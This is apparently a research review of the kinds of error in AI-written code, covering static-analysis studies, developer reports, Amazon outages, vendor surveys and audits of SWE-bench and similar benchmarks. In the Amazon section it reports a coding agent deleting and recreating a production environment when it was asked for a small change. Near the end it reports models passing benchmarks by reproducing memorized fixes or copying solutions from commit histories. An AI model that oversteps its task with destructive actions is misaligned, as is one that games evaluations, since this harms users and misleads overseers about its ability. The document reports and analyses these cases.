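| GPT-3.5 | 185,110 | 94 | 161,056 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 319,643 | 217 | 242,437 | 163 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 574,916 | 451 | 123,180 | 90 |

In Java, the human code had more total flaws than code from two of the models, but the fewest flaws per line. The human functions were about twice as long as the AI ones, so counting flaws per line rather than in total makes the models look worse here, though it makes AI look better in the Kodus data.

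The kinds of flaw seem to contradict the claim, because human code appears to have the high-level mistakes and AI code the local ones. Cotroneo and colleagues sorted the tools' warnings with Orthogonal Defect Classification, an established scheme with types such as "assignment" (errors in setting or using variables), "algorithm" and "checking" (faulty validation or error handling). Human Java code had the most algorithm flaws, more than 96,000, and many problems with exception handling (how a program responds when something goes wrong). AI-written Python code had mostly assignment flaws.

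The warnings measure less than their labels imply, though. The most common algorithm flaw in human Java code was a warning that a function has too many branches, which doesn't show whether its algorithm is correct. A function may have many branches because it handles many edge cases. One of the common exception-handling warnings is for catching every type of error in the same way, so code that doesn't handle errors at all never triggers it. Cotroneo and colleagues note that the models' shorter code may handle fewer errors and edge cases.

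The assignment flaws are just as ambiguous. Qwen2.5-Coder's most common one, with 213,264 cases, was an argument that the function receives but never uses. Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder had been given the first line of the human function, including its arguments. If a refund function receives a currency and ignores it, the tool reports an unused argument, but the mistake may be that the model left out currency conversion. Other unused arguments may be harmless, and the tool can't distinguish them from those that indicate missing logic.

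The refund bug would trigger neither kind of warning, because nothing in the code looks unusual. So the study gives good evidence of differences in style and size, but very little about scenario-level or architectural errors.

Its security results are clearer. GPT-3.5's Python code triggered 13,419 warnings of operating-system command injection, where the computer can end up running a user's text as a command. Human Python code triggered 2,243. About 8% of GPT-3.5's Python functions had at least one security warning, compared with 5.6% of the human ones. In Java the figures were 8% and 3%. Apiiro also found more security problems in AI-written code but attributed many of them to design, whereas the tool in this study searches for suspicious patterns within single functions.

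In September 2026, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo's *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* extended their earlier comparison to C and to 787,562 functions in all. It again found more numerous and more severe security flaws in AI-written Python and Java, but in C, human code had more high-severity memory-safety warnings. Shafique and colleagues' fuzzing likewise found fewer memory errors in AI-written C programs than in the human versions. Improta and colleagues also found that complexity measures explained little about the flaws once they controlled for function size.

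The researchers tested one much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks. Its code had defects on about two thirds of the tasks and security warnings on about a third. The tasks came from a benchmark of functions the researchers had selected because they were especially prone to such issues, so these rates don't show how often the model errs in ordinary work. The warnings didn't disappear with a stronger model, but the trial doesn't show whether the mix of local and high-level errors has changed, and the tools would have trouble detecting such a change.

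### AI code in working repositories

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) examines AI-generated code that people had already selected, edited and added to public projects. The researchers identified this code by explicit signs of AI use, mostly of ChatGPT, and compared it with human-written code of similar size in the same repositories and languages.

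AI-written functions were longer here, averaging 8.2 statements against 5.6 for human-written ones, the reverse of what Cotroneo and colleagues found. Most differences in structure were small. For example, the average number of independent paths through a function was 2.6 for AI and 2.5 for people. AI-written and human-written Java classes were nearly identical on standard design measures. In C++, human-written classes depended on far more other classes than AI-written ones did. Human code also contained more passages repeated across files. None of this suggests that AI-written code is structured worse, although such measures would not detect two services that keep separate refund totals.

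The researchers counted security and quality warnings per 1,000 lines with CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known kinds of flaw.

| Language | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 14.0 | 6.3 |
| C++ | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| C# | 13.3 | 12.2 |
| C | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Java | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Python | 18.6 | 21.7 |
| TypeScript | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Ruby | 0.2 | 1.3 |

AI-written code had more warnings in four languages and fewer in the other four. A single figure for all languages would therefore depend heavily on the mix of languages a company uses. AI-written code had more high-risk warnings than human code in JavaScript (4.0 versus 1.1) but fewer in TypeScript (0.08 versus 0.8), even though the two languages are closely related. About a third of the warnings in human code concerned values that a program stores but never uses, so such flaws are not unique to AI.

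*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, 2026) found that, for every coding assistant studied, more than 15% of commits introduced at least one issue. It is harder to judge whether that rate is high without a comparison to human commits of the same size, checked with the same tools.

In the working repositories, the clearest difference between AI-related and human commits appeared after the code was committed. In the first week, both needed about the same amount of further work. Over 30 and 90 days, developers returned to the AI-related commits more often and changed more lines, though a small group of commits accounted for most of this. AI-related commits were also slightly more likely to be followed within two weeks by commits with words such as "fix" or "revert" in their messages. The delay is consistent with errors that appear only after an unusual sequence of events, but developers also return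 to code because a feature is new and still growing.

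## What developers fix and report

Automated scans would miss the refund bug, but a developer who knows how the shop should work can recognise it, at least once a customer has received too much money. Developers' fixes, complaints and recollections therefore include errors that scanners miss, but they leave out errors that nobody noticed or traced to an AI tool.

### Three sources of reported errors

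Tufano and colleagues drew their 87 types of issue from three sources. The first was public commits from January 2022 to October 2025 on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The researchers searched for commit messages in which developers blamed one of 17 AI tools for a mistake, such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". They found 914 and kept 230 after reading them. More than half were false matches, such as "fix issues reported by Copilot", where the tool had found the problem rather than caused it.

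The second source was ChatGPT conversations that developers had linked to on GitHub. The researchers selected 299 that included code and either an apology from the model or a phrase such as "You're right!". These contained 453 exchanges about a mistake visible in the code ChatGPT had just written. The researchers also tried to collect conversations with Claude and Gemini, but the sites blocked their crawlers.

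The third source was interviews with 17 practitioners and three researchers, recruited through personal contacts. The interviews yielded 185 passages about specific issues.

Across all three sources, 38.8% of the issues concern functional correctness, where the program does the wrong thing. About a quarter are build and static errors, such as broken syntax or a call to a function that doesn't exist. The functional correctness category includes errors at every level, from a wrong list index to an unsuitable algorithm, so the smaller categories are more useful for testing the claim.

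| Issue | 230 commits | 453 exchanges | 185 interview passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and static errors | 58 | 130 | 13 |
| Of these, syntax and type errors | 36 | 42 | 8 |
| Unsuitable algorithm or strategy | 7 | 54 | 10 |
| Missed edge case | 13 | 25 | 6 |
| Wrong condition | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Inadequate error handling | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Incomplete or deleted feature | 10 | 29 | 10 |

### What gets past the developer

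The conversations mostly show errors that developers noticed before adding the code to a project, and the commits show errors they fixed afterwards. Comparing the two gives some idea of which errors developers catch early.

Developers seem to catch unsuitable algorithms before committing code, since these are much rarer in the commits than in the exchanges. Tufano and colleagues conclude that repository histories may understate high-level failures of reasoning. Such errors appear rare in the commits, although nine of the 20 interviewees mentioned them.

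Missed edge cases appear in about 6% of both the exchanges and the commits, so they don't show the same drop. Inadequate error handling is more common in the commits (5%) than in the exchanges (0.2%). A developer who tries out new code with ordinary input will probably notice if the whole approach is wrong, but will have no reason to notice that the program can't handle a missing file. The counts are small, and the commits and conversations come from different projects and tools, so the edge-case figures could hide a moderate difference in either direction.

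Wrong conditions are clearly local errors, yet they make up 5% of the commits and only 1% of the exchanges. Whether an error gets past the developer seems to depend less on its level than on whether it shows the first time someone runs the code. A wrong condition, like a forgotten scenario, may do no harm until an unusual order arrives.

Syntax and type errors are also more common in the commits, at 16% compared with 9%, although a compiler or a first run should expose most of them. The search method may partly explain this. A developer who finds a stray bracket minutes after accepting a suggestion knows where it came from and may write "fix syntax errors caused by me trusting Copilot". Someone fixing the refund total six months later may not know that an AI tool wrote the function, and would probably mention only refunds in the commit message.

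Both searches could easily miss the refund bug. The developer tries a partial refund and a cancellation, both work, and the conversation ends without an apology. When someone later repairs the code, the message describing the fix doesn't mention AI. Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that they miss fixes like this. They also checked 30 conversations without an apology and found relevant issues in only two, so filtering for apologies probably excluded few relevant conversations. But reading more conversations wouldn't reveal a bug that nobody noticed during them.

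The data are also old for a claim about current agents. The commits begin when Copilot mainly completed lines of code, and end in October 2025 because the archive stopped recording the necessary details. The counts combine nearly four years of models, so they can't be used to tell whether local errors fell faster than high-level ones. The conversations took place in a chat window, where the developer often had to run the code and paste the error message back. A current agent would find many of those 130 build errors itself.

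### Lost requirements and poor structure

About 50 of the issues are incomplete features, including a few accidental deletions. Some of these are regressions. In one conversation, a developer asked ChatGPT to add a `Yield` method to an F# program, which it did correctly. When the developer then asked it to extend the program to more types of data, the new version no longer contained the `Yield` methods. This is much like the broken decorators in Cuadron and Gupta's chains of requests, except that here a person was reading each version and objected at once.

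Another 71 issues concern the structure of the code, but not all of them are architectural errors. One type is drift from the project's original architecture, which is close to what engineers mean by a design failure. The group also includes 26 cases of duplicated code, which range from trivial to architectural. In one case, Copilot repeated the same statement on two consecutive lines. In another, an assistant rebuilt a component that already existed elsewhere in the project, and the developer had to point out that the new code should reuse it.

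The 71 unsuitable algorithms are just as mixed. In one case, a developer complained in a commit that Copilot had sorted the options in a poll alphabetically "for no reason". Removing the sorting step may have been enough to fix it. In a more serious case, ChatGPT wrote a program to restore stress marks, which show the stressed part of a word. The program treated the marks as punctuation and split the words at them. This error was architectural, because ChatGPT's repairs were all in the wrong place. It adjusted the spacing, the punctuation and the word matching, but never the step that split the words.

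Tufano and colleagues also recorded the cause of an error where it was clear. They attributed 116 issues to the model and 70 to the developer's instructions.

| Cause | Issues |
|---|---|
| Incomplete statement of requirements | 43 |
| Model lost track during a long conversation | 28 |
| Model invented functions or interfaces | 27 |
| Ambiguous instructions | 24 |
| Model ignored instructions | 24 |
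| Other causes attributed to the model | 37 |
| Wrong instructions | 3 |

The most common cause was incomplete requirements, though it accounted for only 23% of the issues with a known cause. This supports the part of the claim about situations nobody had specified. It also makes some of these errors hard to blame on the assistant. If the requirements left out that a customer might receive a partial refund and then cancel, a human programmer might have made the same mistake, or might have asked.

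### What developers say in interviews

Nineteen of the 20 interviewees said that AI tools write valid-looking code with subtle bugs that are hard to spot by reading it. This is close to the popular claim, but a subtle bug can still be local. In one of the commits, a developer corrected Copilot's update to OpenSSL, a security library. Copilot had changed the version number correctly but had written an invalid checksum, a value that the script uses to verify the downloaded file, so the script would have rejected the correct file. The mistake was in a single value on one line, but nobody could have found it by checking the logic.

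Build errors appear in 7% of the interview passages, compared with 29% of the ChatGPT exchanges. Developers may see fewer of them now that their tools run compilers, or they may not think a missing import is worth mentioning. Interviews can't show which explanation is right, because people remember errors that took an afternoon to fix better than those that took ten seconds.

Interview questions also influence what people mention. Tufano and colleagues began with an open question and then asked about particular categories, including performance. Performance problems came up in 65% of the interviews, a figure that counts everyone who had ever met one, but made up only about 4% of all recorded issues.

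*Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), which is also based on practitioners' accounts, gives similar counts for three kinds of risk: code that overlooks the project's requirements or context (23), code that violates its architecture or design conventions (22), and incorrect or invented code (20). High-level problems are prominent, as the claim would predict, but the paper's topic also favors them. Technical debt means shortcuts and poor structure that make later changes harder, so people discussing it will mention architecture more than syntax errors.

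Developers disagree about whether people make the same mistakes as AI assistants. Eight of Tufano and colleagues' interviewees thought many AI faults resembled human ones, although almost all the interviewees also knew of faults specific to AI. Three compared the code to a junior developer's work but not to a senior colleague's. If they are right, whether AI-written code has relatively more high-level errors than human code depends on how experienced the human developers are.

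### The Amazon outages

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported on an internal Amazon briefing note about a series of outages. The note described incidents with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), which carried the report. It also mentioned new uses of AI for which "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". Fortune (2026) adds that the retail site had four high-severity incidents in one week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. The document originally traced the pattern to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted the reference to AI.

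Amazon disputed the coverage and said the Financial Times had corrected some of its claims. According to Amazon, none of the recent incidents involved AI-written code, and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributed the outage to user error and to systems that let the error spread too far.

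Amazon's reply is about outages within about a week, whereas the note described a pattern over several months, so both could be accurate. Neither identifies the changes behind the earlier incidents. The software company Tessl's blog reports that Amazon had blamed the retail disruption on an erroneous code deployment. That description could mean anything from a wrong condition to two incompatible services, and it doesn't show who or what wrote the code.

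More is known about a separate incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers use to manage their costs. Four people told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Gizmodo reports that Amazon called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue" and described AI's involvement as a coincidence.

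Both explanations may be partly right. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the same system, so tighter permissions would have prevented the outage whoever made the change. But Tessl reports that the task called for only a small modification, which makes deletion a serious misjudgment. The mistake wasn't an error in finished code, and no test of the code would have caught it. Tufano and colleagues' taxonomy lists a data-destructive operation under deployment problems, with one case from the interviews.

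The public accounts describe one piece of outdated advice, one deleted environment and one faulty deployment of unknown origin. They are evidence that AI tools can contribute to expensive failures at a large company, but they contain no confirmed example of AI-written code that was correct in detail but wrong in design. Large outages also happen without coding assistants. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* mentions a more serious 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025, which Amazon attributed to a bug in its automation software.

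### Surveys of engineering leaders

Surveys cover many more companies in much less detail. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a July and August 2026 survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies that develop mission-critical software on complex codebases. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). Undo sells debugging tools, so it benefits if companies worry about bugs.

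Of these leaders, 81% said their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. More than nine in ten had seen code reach production with serious defects, poor optimisation or errors that tests had missed. They estimated that their engineers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code, and that 35% of AI-generated code went into production before the team fully understood it.

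Other vendors' surveys report similar headline results. New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems, found that 82% of respondents had at least one production failure linked to AI-generated code in six months, according to IT Brief UK. Qodo, which sells AI code review, surveyed 500 US engineers and engineering leaders in March 2026 for its report *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident*.

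These percentages are a poor measure of how often AI-written code fails, because a large company needs only one incident to answer yes. Suppose every AI-assisted change has the same independent chance of causing an incident. If a company makes 500 such changes in six months, an 81% chance of at least one incident means about one incident per 300 changes. If it makes 5,000, the same 81% means about one per 3,000. Both companies would be equally likely to answer yes, although the second company's changes cause incidents a tenth as often.

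A company of that size would probably also have had an incident linked to human-written code in those six months, but Stokel-Walker gives no figure for such incidents. There is also no figure for debugging hours before the company adopted AI. Seventy-nine percent of the leaders said their release cycles were no faster than before AI, which is a comparison over time, though it relies on memory.

None of these results separates local errors from high-level ones. An error that tests missed could be a single wrong condition or a failure to handle some sequence of events. Leaders may not know which it was, because an engineer usually traces the fault and they hear only a summary. Mark Williamson, Undo's chief technology officer, told Stokel-Walker that AI remains vulnerable to misunderstood requirements and edge cases. That matches the popular claim, but it is his opinion, not a survey finding.

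Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed more than 1,100 developers and found that 96% did not fully trust AI-written code, according to LeadDev's *You can’t verify all the AI-generated code* (2026). Their caution could be a response to frequent errors or to rare ones that are hard to find. A developer who encountered the refund bug once might distrust every later refund function, including the correct ones.

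## Whether passing the tests means the code is right

The shop's refund code passes all four of its unit tests, yet a customer can receive $130 for a $100 order. Similarly, when researchers report that an agent solved a benchmark problem, they usually mean that its code passed a fixed set of tests. The code may still contain errors that those tests don't catch.

### How SWE-bench scores a patch

For each SWE-bench task, the agent receives a problem report and the code as it stood before the developers fixed the problem. The benchmark then runs two hidden sets of the developers' tests on the agent's patch. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix, so they check whether the patch fixes the problem. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the developers' fix, so they detect regressions. An agent solves the task only if its patch passes every test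 in both sets.

The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so they can miss wrong ones. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a task from seaborn, a charting library, in which a function that fits a curve to data had to handle missing values. The original test used data with values missing from both x and y. One agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two lists differed in length. The patch passed the test, but it fails when only x has missing values.

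That mistake is inside one function, but in a task from Django the untested code is in a different function from the one being tested. The developers changed `escape`, which makes text safe to show on a web page, and also had to adjust `urlize`, which turns web addresses into links. *Probe to Generate* (2026) shows that a patch can leave out the change to `urlize` and still pass, because the tests check only what `escape` returns.

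The PASS_TO_PASS tests also have a gap. Wang, Pradel and Liu point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their pull request. When they also ran the projects' other tests on 877 accepted patches from three agents, 7.8% of the patches failed. One patch made Django store session data in an older format, but Django's existing code for reading that format apparently couldn't decode the result. A test in a file that SWE-bench never ran exposed the problem.

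### How many accepted patches are wrong

Researchers found the same problem in short tasks in 2023, when the EvalPlus project extended HumanEval. A language model wrote difficult inputs for each problem, a program altered them to produce many more, and a reference solution supplied the right answers. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests. The 19% to 29% drop in pass rates that Rahman and colleagues mention came from EvalPlus.

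Audits of SWE-bench began in 2024. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) compared the developers' fixes with 251 accepted patches from an agent that used GPT-4. They judged 32 patches incorrect and 37 incomplete, and found nine that changed different files or functions from those the developers changed. For another 82 patches, the problem report or its comments gave away the solution.

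Judging patches by reading them is risky. Aleithan and colleagues call one patch incorrect because it reverses only the keys of a dictionary, while the developers reversed the whole dictionary. Both patches let programs loop through a Django set in reverse, and they should give the same result, because looping through a Python dictionary in reverse produces its keys in reverse.

Wang and colleagues had a model try to write tests on which the agent's patch and the developers' fix behaved differently. It succeeded for 29.6% of the accepted patches. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches. They found that 22 were certainly wrong and four were correct, and they could not settle the other 51. They estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches are wrong, but this counts only the certain cases, so the true share may be well above that.

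Yu and Cao's SWE-ABS goes further by using deliberately wrong fixes to find gaps in the tests. A model first writes extra tests for the code around the developers' fix. It then writes plausible but wrong fixes that pass the original tests, and whenever one also passes the new tests, it writes another test to catch it. Tests that simply ran more of the code raised the number of tasks on which at least one accepted patch failed from 190 to just 198, out of 500. Using the wrong fixes raised it to 251.

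| Audit | Accepted patches | Share judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Bench+* | 251, from one GPT-4 agent | 31% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877, from three agents | About 11% |
| *UTBoost* | 584, on 26 tasks with weak tests | 16% |
| *SWE-ABS* | 11,041, from 30 agents | 20% |

UTBoost's figure applies only to tasks whose tests the researchers had already found to be weak. When SWE-ABS ran UTBoost's tests on its own 11,041 patches, the tests rejected just 1%. The 31% in SWE-Bench+ comes from the full SWE-bench. For SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks engineers had checked, the same reviewers judged 22% of the patches incorrect or incomplete. The other three rows concern SWE-bench Verified.

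Stronger tests can also be wrong. The SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found that the new tests for 53 of them required details specific to the developers' fix. They corrected those tests before calculating the 20% figure. Leaving out the 53 tasks still gives 1,683 rejected patches, about 15% of the original total. So between a tenth and a fifth of accepted patches from 2025 agents were probably wrong. Under the stronger tests, the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

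### The errors in accepted patches

The SWE-ABS team also classified 100 of the rejected patches by hand. Of these, 47 had wrong logic, 35 fixed the main case but missed edge conditions, and only 14 had a wrong type, a boundary error or an off-by-one error. Yu and colleagues conclude that modern models have largely solved "surface-level code correctness", which is close to the popular claim.

The sample can't support a conclusion that broad, because every patch in it had already passed the developers' tests. Those tests filter out errors that show up on ordinary input, much as a compiler filters out broken syntax. The leading agent failed 106 of the 500 tasks under the original tests and another 83 under the new ones. The breakdown covers only failures that the new tests caught and the original tests missed. Its labels, like those in other taxonomies, also don't match the levels of error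 neatly.

Wang and colleagues' sample of 22 wrong patches is smaller, but its labels are more informative. Eleven patches fixed the reported problem but broke something else. Six fixed it only for some inputs, three made unnecessary changes that altered behaviour, and two had plain mistakes, such as catching an error type the code never defined.

One of the regressions was in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy failed to create an ordinary point and gave an error about imaginary coordinates. The agent made the program skip the check whenever evaluation was off. This allowed ordinary points, but it also allowed points with imaginary coordinates, which the check existed to prevent. The developers instead corrected how the check recognises an imaginary number. The agent's edit changed only one condition in one function, but a reader has to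 consider what else the check was for to see that the edit is wrong.

The audits also contain evidence that agents don't handle fewer cases than people do. Of the 77 patches that Wang and colleagues inspected, 13 behaved differently from the developers' patches because the agent explicitly handled more situations, and only four because the agent left out a change that the developers made. Aleithan and colleagues judged 15 of their 251 patches more thorough than the developers'. Extra handling may, however, contradict what users want or add new defects.

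### Tests that reject correct code

Flawed tests and task descriptions can also make agents look worse than they are. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% had flaws in the tests or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. OpenAI picked hard tasks, so this percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the flawed tasks it found alone make up about 16% of all 500 tasks.

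In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the task description didn't mention. One task was to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, include type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a patch that works but has no function by that name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't specify. A pull request to SymPy fixed three problems in one function, and its tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one.

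Anyone who sorts failures by type will misread such cases as the agent's mistakes. The pylint failure appears as an import error, so it looks like a local mistake. The SymPy failure looks like an incomplete fix and would probably count as a missed edge case. These failures add to the doubts about the 12 unsolved tasks in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, which come from the same benchmark and are the kind that OpenAI selected for its audit. Some of BOBA-Bench's hidden tests have this fault too.

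A model can also pass the tests by using what it memorized from public code during training. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description never clearly asked for, and the model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added it around version 4.1.

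### Where SWE-bench stands now

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July, when it published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks in one review, and engineers found 249 in a separate one. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

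The faults can make correct code fail or incorrect code pass. Some tests are too strict, and some descriptions omit requirements or mislead. Other tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes, which the engineers named as the main issue in 9.4% of all the tasks. A few tests require the wrong answer. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes one for an operator called "is not one of". The test checks the value 3 against a list that doesn't contain it, so the operator should return true, but the test expects false.

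Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, estimated that SWE-Bench Pro accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Datacurve has an interest in the result and used a language model to decide which solutions were right, but its estimates point in the same direction as OpenAI's audit.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. It could have done so because of weak tests, lucky guesses or prior knowledge of the solutions. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent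 of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### What human reviewers reject

Reviewers consider more than whether the code works. METR, which evaluates AI systems, compared test results with human judgment in its August 2025 report *Research Update*. It gave 18 tasks from the open-source projects stdlib-js (15 tasks) and Hypothesis (three) to an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed all the developers' tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff then reviewed one run for each of 15 tasks and found none ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests.

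| Problem | Runs that passed the tests (4) | Runs that failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Core behaviour wrong or missing | 1 | 11 |
| Too few tests | 4 | 10 |
| Documentation missing or poor | 3 | 8 of 9 |
| Formatting, style checks or types | 3 | 8 |
| Other code quality | 2 | 7 |

Only one of the four passing runs had a fault in its core behaviour. The other three did what the task required but lacked tests, and each also lacked documentation, correct formatting or both. These shortcomings don't make a program do the wrong thing, so they are neither local nor high-level errors. METR estimated that the passing runs needed 26 more minutes of work on average, while the original developers had needed 1.3 hours for a typical task. With only four passing runs, the percentages could easily have been different.

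Code can pass its tests and still have structural problems. In one run, the agent had to write a function that cuts text between visible characters, so that an emoji made of several codes stays whole. The function passed all 26 tests, and METR considered its behaviour identical to that of the developers' version. But the agent had written its own code for counting characters, although the project already had a function for that. Such duplication becomes harmful if someone later corrects one copy and forgets the other.

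Each project's maintainers set their own standards, so METR next asked four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI-written pull requests that had passed SWE-bench's tests (*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). METR didn't tell them who had written each one, and it asked them to ignore missing tests. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

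Maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them, so rejection is weak evidence that code is wrong. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches maintainers accept on 34% of tasks scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, scores from maintainers were on average 24 percentage points lower than scores from tests, and METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing pull requests.

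The maintainers' reasons were wrong behaviour, damage to other code and poor code quality. The mix of reasons varied by model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to having only quality problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but also had more passing patches that maintainers considered functionally wrong. So a model with a higher test score can produce more errors that the tests miss, because more of its patches pass.

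The agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments, as human contributors normally can. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. It also checked whether the tests had rejected valid code. Among 31 patches that had failed the tests, it found a valid patch for only one of 27 tasks. This is far fewer than OpenAI's audit would suggest, but METR's sample was small and not random, and OpenAI had deliberately chosen difficult tasks.

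### Which errors a score can count

Suppose 125 agents write the shop's refund code, and 100 of their patches pass the four unit tests. The other 25 contain local errors, such as `>=` in place of `>`. The shop then adds more tests, one at a time, and leaves the patches unchanged.

| Tests | Patches that pass | Score | Failures that look high-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four unit tests | 100 | 80% | 0 of 25 |
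| Add: refund $30, then cancel | 80 | 64% | 20 of 45 |
| Add: refund $100, then cancel | 75 | 60% | 25 of 50 |
| Add: require an exact error message | 60 | 48% | 25 of 65 |

With the original tests, the agents seem to make only local errors. Two scenarios later, half of the known failures are high-level. The last test rejects 15 correct patches because their error messages are worded differently, and someone sorting the failures might well record these as 15 more local errors. The high-level share of recorded errors would then have gone from 0% to 50% and down to 38%, although the code is the same throughout.

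None of these tests runs the support desk's software together with the order system, so all of them would miss a mismatch between two separate refund totals. SWE-ABS has a similar limit because it looks for untested code only within the function or class that the developers changed, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss links between modules. Even its stronger tests are therefore likely to undercount architectural errors.

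Some architectural errors don't yet affect a program's behaviour, so ordinary tests can't catch them. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark that grades patches by what maintainers would require before merging. The task was to create one function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning a program prints. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and wrote the rest directly to the error output. `LOG_WARNING` currently writes to the error output too, so the user sees the correct message. If a developer later makes `LOG_WARNING` write to a file instead, only the first line of each of these warnings will go to the file.

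FrontierCode catches this because a maintainer made it a condition for merging. It combines ordinary tests with limits on which files a patch may change and with a language model that checks the code against written criteria. It can also adapt its tests to the names an agent chose, so that it doesn't reject correct work. In June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. The score gives partial credit for quality, but a patch that breaks a condition for merging gets nothing. Cognition, which built the benchmark, sells a coding agent, and it has since replaced this version with FrontierCode 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. This kind of grading catches errors at more levels than tests alone, but it depends on the maintainer's judgment. Another maintainer might have merged the split warnings and fixed them if `LOG_WARNING` ever changed.

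## Whether models can find the cases they missed

An assistant that writes the shop's refund code may overlook the customer who gets $30 back and then cancels. One possible reason is that the model doesn't know this can happen, so no general question about the code would bring it up. Another is that it knows but doesn't mention it unless asked.

A general prompt such as "What could go wrong here?" can help distinguish these explanations. If the model knows about partial refunds but didn't raise them, the prompt should get it to mention them, and it should then handle them correctly. If it doesn't know about them, general prompts won't help, and someone has to describe the case.

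The specification may also have left the matter open. If the $30 was an apology for a late delivery, the shop may want the customer to keep it and still get $100 back after cancelling, making $130 the right total. A model could raise this question but couldn't answer it, so different models would probably make different choices until someone at the shop decided.

### Defects that developers found later

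*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao et al., November 2026) tests whether agents avoid defects that nobody has mentioned. It uses 212 pairs of pull requests from 35 open-source projects. In each pair, the first pull request makes a requested change but introduces a defect, and the second repairs the defect, typically about three months later. The agent gets the project as it was before both pull requests, along with a description of the requested change. Hidden tests check whether it made the change and whether it avoided the defect.

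One pair comes from pytest, a testing tool for Python. A contributor changed how pytest recognises a virtual environment, a folder that holds the packages installed for one project. The new code looked for Python's standard marker file. Environments made with conda, another popular tool, did not have that file, so pytest began to collect test files from installed packages.

On average, eleven models completed the requested change in 60.7% of the tasks, but completed it and avoided the defect in only 14.8%. When five of the models received a description of the defect and the developers' code that contained it, they repaired it 91.2% of the time.

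Patel and colleagues conclude that models struggle to recognise these defects rather than to repair them. But the 91.2% doesn't show that the models already knew the cases, because the description identified the cases for them. A general reminder is a better test, and the researchers tried two. They asked the agent to consider edge cases and missing details while it worked in one test, and to review its finished code in the other.

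| Model | Change made and defect avoided, no reminder | With edge-case reminder | With self-review | Defect repaired once described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% | 32% | 24% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25% | 33% | 36% | 92% |
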